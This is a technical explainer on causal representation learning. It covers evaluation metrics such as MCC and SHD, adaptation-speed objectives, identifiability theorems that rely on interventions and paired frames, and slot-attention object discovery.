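Consistency is easier to achieve than correctness, and one can check it without knowing the true variables. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes comparing the variables learned from different random starts. However, networks can consistently learn the wrong variables. If the training method favours variables that explain many pixels at once, every network might learn the total brightness of the room, which mixes light from the lamp with daylight from the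 window.

Collecting more of the same data wouldn't correct this. More evidence normally reduces the effect of a mistaken starting assumption, because it fits some alternatives better than others. Here the alternatives fit equally well, so the bias determines which one is chosen, whether there are a thousand frames or a billion.

Predictive accuracy doesn't determine the variables. *From Observation to Insight* cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which networks learned to predict planetary orbits accurately, but further tests indicated that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. The experiment concerned laws of motion more than the choice of variables, but it shows that a network can predict well without learning the expected mechanism. Architecture and training can supply a useful default choice of variables, but checking whether it is right requires labels, knowledge of how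 the images arose, or data in which something changes.

### Scoring the variables and the graph

When the true variables are known, researchers often score an encoder with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compute the absolute correlation between each learned variable and each true one, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average, which is the MCC. Suppose learned variable a has correlations of 0.1 with the lamp and 0.9 with the cup, while b has correlations of 0.8 with the lamp and 0.2 with the cup. The best pairing is a with the cup and b with the lamp, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

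An MCC of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because completely mixed variables can score well above zero. In the worked example, u and v each have an absolute correlation of about 0.71 with both true variables, so their MCC is about 0.71. A companion score, R², measures how much of the variance in the true variables the learned ones can predict. It would be 1 here, because u and v together determine z₁ and z₂. R² therefore shows whether the learned variables contain the information in the true ones, but not whether each learned variable matches one true variable.

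Correlations between the true variables can also inflate the MCC. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) works through a case with three true variables. In its extreme version, the encoder recovers the first variable perfectly but outputs the sum of the other two twice. If those two have correlation ρ, the score is

MCC = (1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2))/3.

This gives 0.80 when ρ = 0 and 0.97 when ρ = 0.8, although the encoder has mixed the variables in the same way. Causally related variables are often correlated, so this problem is hard to avoid in causal representation learning. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) warns that high MCC and R² scores can be misleading for such variables.

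Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the missing, extra and reversed arrows in the learned graph. In the original table model, the true arrows are L → C and W → C, because the lamp and the person's goal both affect the cup. Suppose a learner returns L → C, C → W and L → W. The first arrow is right, the second is reversed and the third is extra, so the distance is 2. Some researchers count a reversed arrow as one missing and one extra, which would make the distance 3.

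A lower SHD is better, but a graph with no arrows would also score 2 here because it misses both true arrows. An SHD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many arrows the true graph has. Computing it also requires matching the learned variables to the true ones. For mixtures such as u and v, it is unclear which true arrows the learned ones should be compared with.

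## Training an encoder by how fast the model adapts

In the dimmer example, a preference for sparse changes could separate the true variables from their mixtures only after someone used the dimmer differently. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019; published at ICLR 2020) uses such changes as a training signal. The method trains a model on one distribution, changes the distribution, and measures how well the model performs while it learns from a few new examples. If most changes alter only one mechanism, a model with the right variables and arrows should have little to relearn. The paper uses this measure first to learn the direction of a single arrow and then to train a very small encoder.

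### Two models of the same pair

Suppose A causes B, as rain causes people to open umbrellas, and each variable has N possible values. The learner gets pairs of values but no information about which variable is the cause, so it fits two models. One consists of P(A) and P(B | A), the other of P(B) and P(A | B). With enough data, both models assign each pair a probability equal to its observed frequency, so they fit equally well.

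The method then goes through these steps:

1. Fit both models to a large sample from the training distribution.
2. Draw a new distribution for A at random and leave P(B | A) alone. Nobody tells the learner what changed.
3. Show both models 20 pairs from the new distribution, in two batches of ten. Each model assigns a probability to a batch before it takes a learning step on that batch.
4. Shift the learner's belief towards the direction whose model gave the new pairs the higher total probability.
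5. Return both models to their state after step 1, and repeat from step 2 with another change.

The number of new samples has to be small, because with plenty of new data both models would fit the new distribution equally well.

### What each model has to relearn

P(A) has N probabilities that sum to 1, so N − 1 of them are free. P(B | A) has one such distribution for each value of A, so it has N(N − 1) free numbers. When only P(A) changes, the correct model has to relearn N − 1 numbers. In the other model, both P(B) and P(A | B) depend on P(A), because P(B) averages over the values of A and Bayes' rule gives P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B). That model has to relearn N(N − 1) + (N − 1) = N² − 1 numbers. For N = 10, the correct model has to relearn 9 numbers and the other model 99.

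The example of the thirstier person at the table has N = 2. In a model that runs from goal to cup, one number changes, the probability that the person wants the cup. In a model that runs from cup to goal, two numbers change, the probability that the cup moves and the probability that the person wants the cup when it hasn't moved. The formula also counts the probability that the person wants the cup when it has moved, but this stays at 100% because only a person who wants the cup moves it.

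Bengio and colleagues also prove that if part of a model has the right causes as inputs and has perfectly learned a mechanism that hasn't changed, its expected gradient on the new data is zero. Adaptation therefore doesn't change that part on average.

They tested the prediction with N = 10, using 100 training distributions and 100 changes to each, for 10,000 runs in all. The correct model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually reached the same fit.

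### Turning speed into a training signal

To learn the direction by gradient descent, the method needs a score that varies smoothly with the learner's belief. Bengio and colleagues use the regret

R = −log[σ(γ) L_A→B + (1 − σ(γ)) L_B→A].

Each L is the product of the probabilities a model assigned to the new examples as it adapted, so a model that adapts slowly gets a low L. The sigmoid σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ) converts γ, which can be any real number, into a weight between 0 and 1, which serves as the belief that A causes B.

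The slope of the regret with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L_A→B − log L_B→A. Suppose the learner starts with γ = 0, a belief of 0.5 in A → B, and the new examples are three times as probable under A → B as under B → A. Then Δ is about 1.1, σ(γ + Δ) is 0.75, and the slope is −0.25, so gradient descent raises γ. Bayes' rule gives the same value, 0.75, for the probability of A → B after this evidence.

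Over many changes, the belief converges to 1 if A → B has the higher log-likelihood on average, and to 0 otherwise. In the experiments, it started at 0.5 and converged to the correct direction within 500 changes for both N = 10 and N = 100.

### Learning the encoder's angle

So far, the learner has received A and B directly. In the encoder experiment, it receives only two mixtures of them. The cause A follows a normal distribution with variance 4, and B is a randomly drawn function of A plus noise with variance 1. During training, A has mean 0. Each change moves that mean to a random value between −4 and 4 and leaves the function unchanged.

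A hidden decoder rotates each pair (A, B) by −45° to produce the observed pair (X, Y). The encoder rotates (X, Y) by an angle of its own and outputs (U, V). If θ is the sum of the two angles, then

U = A cos θ − B sin θ and V = A sin θ + B cos θ.

An encoder angle of +45° makes θ zero and recovers A and B exactly. An angle of −45° also works, because the total rotation is then a quarter turn, which only swaps the two variables and reverses the sign of one. At an angle of 0°, U and V are equal-weight mixtures of A and B, and neither causal direction between them has an advantage.

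In each of 1,000 rounds, the researchers trained a U → V model and a V → U model for 20 steps on the original distribution and let them adapt for five steps to a changed one. They then adjusted γ and the encoder's angle together to reduce the regret. Without the learner being told which variable had changed, the angle converged to +45°, so U recovered the cause and V the effect, and the belief moved towards the correct direction, U → V.

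The method succeeded, but on a very small problem. The encoder had only one number to learn, and its design assumed that the decoder was a rotation. A separate procedure also refitted the distribution of the supposed cause after each change, so the score measured only how fast the conditional part adapted. In the correct causal direction, that part did not need to change.

A more flexible encoder could lower the regret by shrinking U and V towards a constant, which would make them easy to predict but throw away the information about A and B. A rotation avoids this problem because it cannot shrink anything. An encoder for the camera frames would have about six million inputs instead of two, and it would need some other safeguard, such as requiring that a decoder can redraw the frame. Bengio and colleagues call their encoder the simplest possible and leave richer ones to future work.

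### The argument and its weak step

The case for using adaptation speed has four steps:

- Most distribution shifts alter one or a few mechanisms.
- A model with the right variables and arrows keeps each mechanism in a separate part, so it has to relearn only the parts whose mechanisms changed.
- A model with fewer numbers to relearn needs fewer examples.
- The right model therefore adapts fastest, and a learner can find it by choosing the fastest.

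Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, examined the link between fewer numbers and faster learning. They point out that the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the learning method in question, typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. For variables with K possible values, they use a bound of the form

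expected error after T examples ≤ (δ/h + hG²) / (2√T),

where h sets the step size and G limits the size of a gradient. The two models differ mainly in δ, the squared distance between a model's parameters before the change and the parameters it needs afterwards. An upper bound can't prove that one model is faster, but in their simulations a larger distance did go with a larger remaining error after 100 steps.

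When the change affects the cause, the distance is much smaller in the correct direction. The models store probabilities as scores on a logarithmic scale, where Bayes' rule becomes addition, so a change in the cause's scores appears in full in each of the K lists that make up P(cause | effect). The squared distance is therefore at least K times as large in the wrong direction, which agrees with the parameter count.

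The count is a poor guide to other changes. Le Priol and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of variables with K = 20 and drew the original probabilities in two ways. The "dense" method, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, makes every list of probabilities equally likely. With the "sparse" method, each value of the cause tends to lead to only a few values of the effect.

| What changes | Numbers to relearn, correct direction | Numbers to relearn, wrong direction | Faster direction, dense | Faster direction, sparse |
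|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the cause | 19 | 399 | Correct, clearly | Correct, slightly |
| Effect, made independent of the cause | 380 | 399 | Wrong | Neither |
| Effect, for one value of the cause | 19 | 399 | Neither | Correct, slightly |

The second row refutes the conjecture that the correct model always adapts fastest. Bengio and colleagues had expected the correct model to have a smaller advantage when the effect's mechanism changed, but the model with the wrong causal direction adapted faster. The third row is evidence against the counting argument, which predicts as large an advantage as in the first row, while the simulations show hardly any.

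A model with the wrong causal direction can adapt faster, most clearly when the two variables are almost independent from the start. Suppose the person's wishes barely affect where the cup goes, and a visitor then starts moving it around. A goal-to-cup model stores a separate distribution of cup positions for each goal and has to revise all of them. A cup-to-goal model stores one overall distribution of cup positions and has to revise only that, because the cup's position is still almost independent of the goal.

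More generally, for an intervention on the effect, the difference between the correct model's distance and the wrong model's is

(K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − r²),

where s* contains the effect's new scores, and the centre c and radius r depend on the original distribution. The correct direction has the advantage only if s* lies within r of c. Under the dense recipe r is small, so most random interventions land outside.

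These cases matter for Bengio's hypothesis because agents often act directly on effects, as the visitor does when dragging the cup across the table. The method was supposed to learn from such actions, among other changes.

### What survives

The model with the correct causal direction still adapts faster when the cause changes, and this has been proved for variables that take a fixed number of values. For normally distributed variables with linear relationships, Le Priol and colleagues found that the correct model adapted slightly faster when the cause changed, and that both models adapted equally fast when the effect changed.

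Under the dense recipe, the model with the correct causal direction still adapted faster when averaged over five interventions on the cause and five on the effect, because its lead after interventions on the cause exceeded its deficit after interventions on the effect. Under the sparse recipe, interventions on the effect produced errors about ten times as large as interventions on the cause, and neither direction was clearly better on average.

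The dense recipe also makes the original test easier than it looks. It tends to give the effect a more even distribution than the cause, because the effect's probabilities are averages over many lists. Anyone who knew the recipe could guess the direction from the training data alone, and would be wrong about 40% of the time with two values but only 0.1% of the time with ten. The sparse recipe removes this clue and much of the correct direction's advantage.

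Adaptation speed is useful evidence when the learner has reason to think a cause changed, and much weaker evidence otherwise. One remedy is to infer which variable changed. In his November 2020 lecture, Bengio described a method by Ke and colleagues that does this for graphs with more than two variables. It fits neural networks to ordinary data, scores possible graphs on data from unknown interventions, and adjusts the probability it assigns to each arrow. With enough interventions, it recovered small graphs perfectly, and guessing the target of each intervention made it faster. But the method is given the variables, so it does not train an encoder.

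### Measuring the loss without adapting

If only the distribution of the cause has changed, P(effect | cause) should predict the new data without relearning. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (Li, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) therefore skips the adaptation. It trains a model to predict each variable from the other, measures how much each model's loss rises on the new data, and chooses the direction with the smaller rise. With ten values per variable, this method identified the cause in all 100 runs after 3 iterations, compared with 33 iterations for the method based on adaptation speed.

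The shortcut can fail because a loss may also rise when the new cases are harder to predict. In the table model, when the share of people who want the cup goes from 20% to 60%, the loss rises by 0.22 for predicting the cup from the goal and by 0.26 for predicting the goal from the cup, in natural-log units. The method correctly picks the goal as the cause. But if the share goes from 50% to 90%, the rises are 0.22 and 0.07, and the method wrongly picks the cup's movement as the cause. Li and colleagues derive this bias and argue that it will usually be small. In their tests, the score always gave the right direction.

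They also built a case where adaptation speed fails even though only the cause changes. They gave the cause a distribution with a complicated hidden structure, so relearning it was harder than relearning both parts of the wrong model. Their score, which ignores the cause's own distribution, was more reliable there. The score also worked on real measurements of altitude and temperature, but not after they added a lot of noise.

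Li and colleagues reran the encoder experiment with two hidden variables and one unknown angle. Their method came close to 45° after about 220 iterations and 34 seconds, while using adaptation speed took about 410 iterations and 319 seconds. The experiment does not show whether either method could train an encoder with millions of parameters.

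## Learning variables from interventions, paired observations and video

The encoder trained by adaptation speed had to learn only one angle. Theorems from 2022 and later cover nearly any encoder, provided the data contain interventions. The data can be separate sets of frames for each intervention, pairs of frames from before and after a change, or video with a record of which variable somebody changed. More information about each change allows weaker assumptions elsewhere, but data that include it are usually harder to collect.

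### Why one change rules out mixtures

In the earlier example of the lamp with the dimmer, z₁ is the brightness and z₂ is the cup's position. Suppose an experimenter films two sets of frames, both times setting the dimmer at random and ignoring everything else on the table. Her settings have variance 1 in both sets, but they average 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The cup's mechanism and the camera stay the same, and nobody tells the learner what she did.

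Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove a theorem that covers this case. For the dimmer, the core of the proof comes down to four steps:

1. The probability density of a frame is a product of the lamp's mechanism, the cup's mechanism, and a factor for how much the camera stretches or squeezes the space around that frame.
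2. Divide the frame's density in the second set by its density in the first. The cup's mechanism and the camera's factor are the same in both sets, so they cancel. What remains is exp(z₁ − ½). A frame with z₁ = 1 is about 1.65 times as likely in the second set as in the first, and a frame with z₁ = 0 about 0.61 times.
3. Suppose a learned model with variables v₁ and v₂ fits both sets, and the only difference between them in this model is how someone sets v₁. The same division then gives a function of v₁ alone.
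4. Both ratios describe the same frame, so they are equal. If v₂ varies while v₁ stays fixed, the ratio stays fixed, and so does z₁, because exp(z₁ − ½) takes each value only once. The lamp's brightness therefore depends on v₁ alone.

The earlier mixtures u and v fail this test. Since z₁ = (u + v)/√2, the ratio in those coordinates is exp((u + v)/√2 − ½), which depends on both u and v. As before, the learner can reject these mixtures only by assuming a sparse change, here a change to exactly one variable.

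### Separate datasets for each intervention

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' general theorem requires two different perfect interventions on every variable, so ten variables need 20 datasets. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but, in this setting, leaves it random, as the experimenter does with the dimmer. The learner has to know the number of variables and which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable that is. The decoder must be smooth and invertible. The data then determine the causal graph and every variable, up to the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each. The theorem assumes no particular form for the mechanisms and doesn't require a dataset without interventions.

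With only two variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough, together with an observational dataset. The difficulty here is that the learner might match the datasets to the wrong variables, treating the lamp's dataset as the cup's and vice versa. Mixtures can then fit the data, but only through a coincidence between the old and new mechanisms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude such coincidences with a genericity condition. If z₁ may cause z₂, and p̃₂ is the distribution that the intervention gives z₂, there must be some continuous function φ for which

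E₀[φ(p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁))] ≠ E₁[φ(p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁))].

E₀ is the average over the observational data, and E₁ is the average over the data with an intervention on z₁. They argue that only finely tuned mechanisms would violate this.

Interventions that leave a variable dependent on its causes are generally not enough to identify the real variables. If someone changes only the noise term in the cup's mechanism, a model that treats the independent noise terms as the real variables explains the change just as well.

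Even a successful learner cannot predict an intervention's effect in units such as centimetres, because the scale of each variable remains arbitrary. But the strength of each causal arrow, measured by how much cutting it changes the joint distribution, is the same in every equivalent solution.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable theorem with normalizing flows, neural networks that are invertible by design and give an exact probability for each observation. They trained a separate flow for every combination of causal graph and intervention targets, and compared how well each predicted new data. Across 50 simulated systems, the correct combination usually predicted best, and only the correct models reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) close to 1. However, each observation consisted of just two numbers. Trying every graph would also be impractical for larger systems,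 since ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

### Training an encoder to tell datasets apart

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes more about the variables and needs fewer interventions. In its model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise, while the decoder can be any smooth one-to-one function. An observational dataset and one perfect intervention per variable (11 datasets for ten variables) are then enough to determine the variables up to their order and a constant scale factor for each, even if the intervention targets are unknown.

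They show that this number of interventions is the minimum, and that imperfect interventions reveal less about the causal graph. If the interventions change the strength of some arrows without cutting all the arrows into the target, the data determine only which variables are upstream of which. If the interventions change only the noise, the data are compatible with any causal graph.

Their training method is contrastive, meaning that the network learns by telling two kinds of data apart. Suppose the cup's position is normally z₂ = 0.5z₁ + noise with variance 1. A visitor instead places the cup around position 2, again with variance 1, whatever the brightness. Given equal numbers of frames from both situations, the log-odds that a frame comes from the visitor's dataset are

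½(z₂ − 0.5z₁)² − ½(z₂ − 2)².

The first term measures how badly the ordinary mechanism predicts the cup's position, and the second measures how badly the visitor's habit predicts it. For a dim lamp and a cup at the visitor's favourite spot (z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2), the log-odds are 2, which is a probability of 88%. For z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, the log-odds are −0.5, which is a probability of 38%. To get these probabilities right, a classifier must extract the relevant information about brightness and position from the pixels.

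Buchholz and colleagues build this formula into the last layer of the network. For each intervention i with target t, the network computes

gᵢ(x) = αᵢ − βᵢhₜ(x)² + γᵢhₜ(x) + ⟨h(x), wᵢ⟩².

Here h(x) is the encoder's output for frame x, and ⟨h(x), wᵢ⟩ is a weighted sum of all the learned variables. That last term stands for the target's ordinary mechanism, so the nonzero weights in wᵢ, apart from the target's own, show which variables cause the target. Training works as follows:

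1. Draw frames from the observational dataset and from dataset i in equal proportions.
2. Compute gᵢ(x) and convert it to a probability that the frame comes from dataset i.
3. Penalize the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct dataset, and add these penalties up over all interventions.
4. Add a penalty that is zero only if the learned arrows form no loops, and the usual penalty on the absolute weights of the arrows.
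5. Adjust the encoder, the weights and the other parameters together by gradient descent.

The method needs no decoder because the network never has to reconstruct a frame. It also avoids the collapse that was a risk for flexible encoders trained by adaptation speed, because an encoder with constant output couldn't distinguish the datasets.

With five hidden variables and 100 observed numbers, the method's MCC was 0.99, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On computer-drawn images of balls, where the hidden variables were the balls' coordinates, the method's MCC was 0.87 for two balls, 0.94 for five and 0.89 for ten. The ten-ball experiment used a million images, half of them from interventions.

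Training can fail to find the variables even when the data determine them. In a test covered by the theorem, with a linear decoder and interventions that shifted no averages, the method scored 0.90 with a linear encoder but only 0.05 with a nonlinear one. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the low score to training, which often settles on a poor solution unless the interventions shift the target's average.

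### Pairs of frames

In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) give the learner two views of the same scene, one from before an intervention and one from after. Only the noise term of the variable intervened on differs between the views, and no label identifies that variable.

A pair contains more information than two unrelated frames. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, and someone replaces the lamp's brightness with a new random value from the same distribution. The frames from before and after the change then have the same distribution, so comparing them as two unpaired sets reveals nothing. Within each pair, however, the brightness changes and the cup stays where it was, while u and v both change. A learner that looks for variables that change one at a time can therefore reject u and v.

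This test fails if the lamp affects the cup, because a change to the lamp then alters both variables. Brehmer and colleagues solve the problem with noise encodings, the noise values that would have produced the scene under the ordinary mechanisms. Suppose again that z₂ = 0.5z₁ + e₂, and that e₁ is the brightness.

| Scene | Brightness z₁ | Cup z₂ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
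| After someone turns up the lamp | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| After a visitor moves the cup instead | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each intervention changes exactly one noise encoding, even when it changes both variables. The learner needs perfect interventions for the next step, recovering the variables from the encodings. The visitor chooses the cup's new position without regard to the lamp, so that position is independent of the earlier scene. The new e₂ still depends on the earlier scene, because it equals the new position minus half the brightness. The learner can therefore look for the function of the encodings that is independent of the earlier scene after an intervention.

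The proof also shows why the learner needs no labels. With n variables, a pair is described by 2n numbers, but the pairs for one target vary in only n + 1 directions, n for the first scene and one for the new value. Each target has its own (n + 1)-dimensional surface, so the learner can sort the pairs by surface. If the variables are continuous and the data include perfect, random interventions on each of them, the pairs determine the variables, up to order and rescaling, and the causal graph.

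Brehmer and colleagues train a variational autoencoder. The encoder computes noise encodings for both frames, and the more an encoding changes between them, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the intervention's target. The model then sets the remaining encodings equal across the two frames, and a decoder redraws both. The loss penalizes inaccurate redrawing and encodings that are improbable under the causal assumptions. Additional networks learn the functions that turn encodings into causal variables. An earlier version learned an explicit graph at the same time and tended to get stuck on a wrong one, because it is hard to learn either the variables or the graph without the other.

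In a simulation of a robot arm pressing illuminated buttons, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the variables and found the correct graph. A similar model that assumed independent factors scored 0.34. Both models identified the intervention targets almost perfectly, so recognizing which variable changed is not enough to represent it properly. The method worked reliably with up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, like the lamp in the original table model.

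Von Kügelgen and colleagues call a pair of views counterfactual when the second shows the same situation as it would have been with one thing different. Such pairs are rare outside simulators, which can rerun a scene with the same random numbers. Two video frames a few seconds apart rarely qualify, because the daylight may have shifted or the person may have leaned back in the meantime, yet the second frame has to come late enough for the effects of the intervention to appear. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of before-and-after images, notes that earlier work often assumes shared noise. Brehmer and colleagues doubt that real sequences fit their own assumption exactly and leave open whether it is a useful approximation.

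### Video with labelled interventions

A learner can use consecutive video frames that don't share noise if it has other information about what changed. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) add a list of ones and zeros to each frame, marking which variables somebody has just intervened on, but not their new values. They assume that each variable depends only on the previous time step, that the ordinary mechanisms stay the same over time, and that a frame determines the values of all the variables. A variable can have several dimensions, such as an object's position in space. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a successor, iCITRIS, which also allows variables to affect each other within a time step.

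The labels help only if they distinguish the variables. If people always change two variables together, or never change either, the learner may be unable to separate them. For example, if a ball's horizontal and vertical positions are normally distributed with stable variances, any pair of perpendicular axes may describe its motion equally well.

An intervention may also affect only part of a variable. Lippe and colleagues imagine a ball that rolls around inside one of two boxes. An intervention moves it to the other box but keeps its position relative to the walls. This identifies only which box the ball is in, even though the ball's overall position seems a natural variable. The position within the box could equally belong to another variable.

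They call the part that an intervention affects the minimal causal variable. They define it by splitting a variable Cᵢ into two parts that together determine it. One part, the invariant part, must be independent of whether an intervention took place, given the variable's causes. The two parts must also be independent of each other, given the causes and whether an intervention took place. The minimal split puts as much information as possible into the invariant part, and the other part is the minimal causal variable, which here is the identity of the box. The minimal causal variable therefore depends on the available interventions as well as on the scene. If an intervention also moved the ball within the box, the minimal causal variable would be the ball's full position.

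CITRIS sorts the encoder's outputs into one group for each labelled variable, plus group 0 for everything else. If z is the representation of one frame and z′ that of the next, the model predicts

p(z′ | z, I) = p(z′₀ | z) × p(z′₁ | z, I₁) × … × p(z′_K | z, I_K).

Each group may use the whole previous frame but only its own intervention label. Suppose the lamp's group contained some information about the cup. When somebody moved the cup, the lamp's group would jump even though its own label was 0, and the model would predict it badly. The training loss is

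loss = error in redrawing the next frame + Σᵢ KL(encoder's distribution for z′ᵢ ‖ p(z′ᵢ | z, Iᵢ)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output is from the prediction. The term for group 0 has a slightly lower weight, usually 0.99. This small discount moves information that no intervention affects into group 0. Lippe and colleagues prove that the best such model recovers the minimal causal variables, as long as no intervention label is completely determined by another.

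During training, a second network tries to predict the labels from each group. This pushes the lamp's group to carry information about the lamp's label, and about other labels only as far as they are correlated with it. On rendered videos of a teapot with changing position, rotation, colours and lighting, the learned groups accounted for 96% of the variance in their true variables on average, compared with 79% without the second network. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) found that CITRIS failed on a simple physical system and on synthetic images of it.

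The labels CITRIS needs are a demanding requirement, because whoever writes them must already have a list of variables. CITRIS can then work out what each variable looks like, but the labeller has partly chosen the variables. BISCUIT, a later method, replaces the labels with a record of the learner's own actions.

### When interventions are not clean

The main objection to this approach is that it is circular. To intervene on exactly one variable, someone would normally have to know what the variables are, which is what the learner is supposed to discover. Accidental interventions rarely change only one variable. For example, a visitor who drags a cup across a table also casts a shadow and may distract the person sitting there.

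Laboratory biology comes closer to the ideal. Moran and Aragam describe Perturb-seq, in which researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt or activate a chosen gene and then measure the activity of many genes in single cells. This yields a separate dataset for each intervention, but not before-and-after pairs, because measuring a cell destroys it. But a gene's activity is one of the low-level measurements, and disrupting the gene may affect several high-level biological processes at once.

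One reply is to allow interventions on several variables together. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, give an example with three variables and three datasets, each of which holds two variables constant and lets one vary. If an encoder outputs typical mixtures of these variables, all three outputs vary in every dataset. Their method therefore trains the encoder to keep as many outputs constant as possible, with safeguards against outputs that never vary.

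Learning variables from interventions works if, for any two variables, some dataset fixes the first and leaves the second free. This can take far fewer datasets than there are variables. Suppose the variables are numbered in binary and, for each digit, one dataset fixes all the variables with a 0 in that place and another fixes all those with a 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so each is free in some dataset that fixes the other. For 100 variables, 14 datasets are enough. However, the theorem behind this requires interventions that hold variables exactly constant and a linear decoder, which rules out camera images.

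*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) allows any mechanism to change between datasets without requiring perfect interventions, provided the changes are varied enough. How much the learner can recover depends on the Markov network, which links two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. A learner that fits the data with as few links as possible recovers this network. Each learned variable may still mix the true variable with its "intimate neighbours", which are the neighbours linked to all of the true variable's other neighbours.

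This result is quite strong for a chain of three variables. The learner recovers the middle variable unmixed, and each end may be mixed only with the middle. The result is weaker for the table example, where all three variables are linked. The lamp and the person's goal both affect the cup, and they become dependent on each other once we know whether the cup moved. Without clean interventions, every learned variable could therefore be a mixture of lamp, goal and cup, even in a version with continuous variables and the ten varied datasets that the theorem requires.

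Discrete hidden variables can be learned without interventions. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026), the hidden variables are binary, like "lamp on" or "wants the cup", and each observed quantity depends on only some of them. Rotations such as u and v are impossible because they would produce values other than 0 and 1. One could still relabel the combinations of values, as when "matches" replaced "has chairs" in the rooms example, but the restrictions on how hidden variables affect observations help to exclude such relabellings. Under further conditions, and for all but exceptional parameter values, a single observational dataset of unlimited size determines the hidden variables up to their order.

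In training, the method first fits the hidden variables and their links to the observations, then draws artificial samples of the hidden variables from the fitted model, and finally searches for a causal graph that explains those samples. As is usual with purely observational data, the search may not determine the direction of every arrow. Zhang, Wang and Gu tested the method on educational assessments, where a hidden variable might be the mastery of a skill, and on synthetic images. The method is better suited to tests in which each question draws on a few skills than to camera images in which switching off one lamp changes nearly every pixel.

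A learner could also identify only the concepts somebody is interested in, instead of the complete set of causal variables, as Rajendran and colleagues proposed in 2024. The dimmer example shows how little data a single variable can require. The ratio of the two densities was exp(z₁ − ½), so the output of a perfect classifier that separates the experimenter's two sets of frames rises steadily with the lamp's brightness. The classifier doesn't need to identify the cup's position or the person's goal. But the experimenter still has to change only the lamp. If she also moved the cup whenever she filmed the second set, the classifier's output would again mix the lamp's brightness with the cup's position.

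## Controllable objects

The theorems about interventions assume that somebody changes one variable at a time, like an experimenter adjusting only the dimmer. A robot could do this itself by pushing things and watching what happens. Yoshua Bengio's phrase "controllable objects" suggests that the variables worth learning are those a robot would discover this way. But the phrase combines two questions that researchers have mostly studied separately: how to find objects in an image, and how to find out what an action can change.

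### Three tests for an object

Something may count as one object by any of three tests. It may look like one thing in an image because it has an even colour or a closed outline. Its parts may move together, keeping their positions relative to each other. Or an action may be able to change it while leaving everything else almost unchanged. An ordinary cup passes all three tests, so people rarely need to distinguish them, but other things pass only some.

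| | Looks like one thing | Moves as one | An action can change it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup's shadow | Yes | Roughly, though it stretches | No |
| A cup glued to its saucer | Often not | Yes | Only as a pair |
| The moon | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who wants to move a cup's shadow has to move the cup, the lamp or something else that blocks the light. If a blue cup is glued to a white saucer, every push moves both, even though they look like two things. The moon looks and moves like one thing, but nobody can move it.

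A learner that sees only still images can distinguish objects only by their appearance. With video, it can also check what moves together. It needs a record of actions to identify a controllable factor, which is an aspect of the environment that some course of action can change while leaving other aspects almost unchanged.

### How slot attention divides an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method on which much later work on object discovery builds. A slot is a short list of numbers that can describe any one object in a scene. The method fills the slots as follows:

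1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Each vector describes what is at one place in the image and where that place is.
2. The starting values of the slots come at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread the network has learned. Because all slots share it, no slot starts out reserved for cups.
3. The network computes a similarity score between every slot and every feature vector. For each feature vector, it converts the scores into shares that sum to 1 across the slots, so a slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if other slots lose some.
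4. Each slot takes an average of the feature vectors, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, for three rounds in the experiments.
6. A decoder draws each slot separately. For each slot it produces a picture and a mask, which determines where that picture shows. The masked pictures add up to a redrawn image, and training reduces the difference between this image and the original.

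Suppose there are two slots and two patches, one from a cup and one from a lamp. The cup patch scores 2 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2, so slot 1 gets 88% of it and slot 2 gets 12%. The lamp patch has the opposite scores. Slot 1 then receives an average that is 88% cup and 12% lamp, so it usually resembles the cup patch more closely in the next round and gains a larger share of it. In this way, a small random difference at the start can grow into a clear division of the image.

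No step defines what an object is. The division into objects probably arises because each slot can hold only limited information and the decoder renders each slot separately, so one whole cup is easier to describe in a slot than half a cup and half a lamp.

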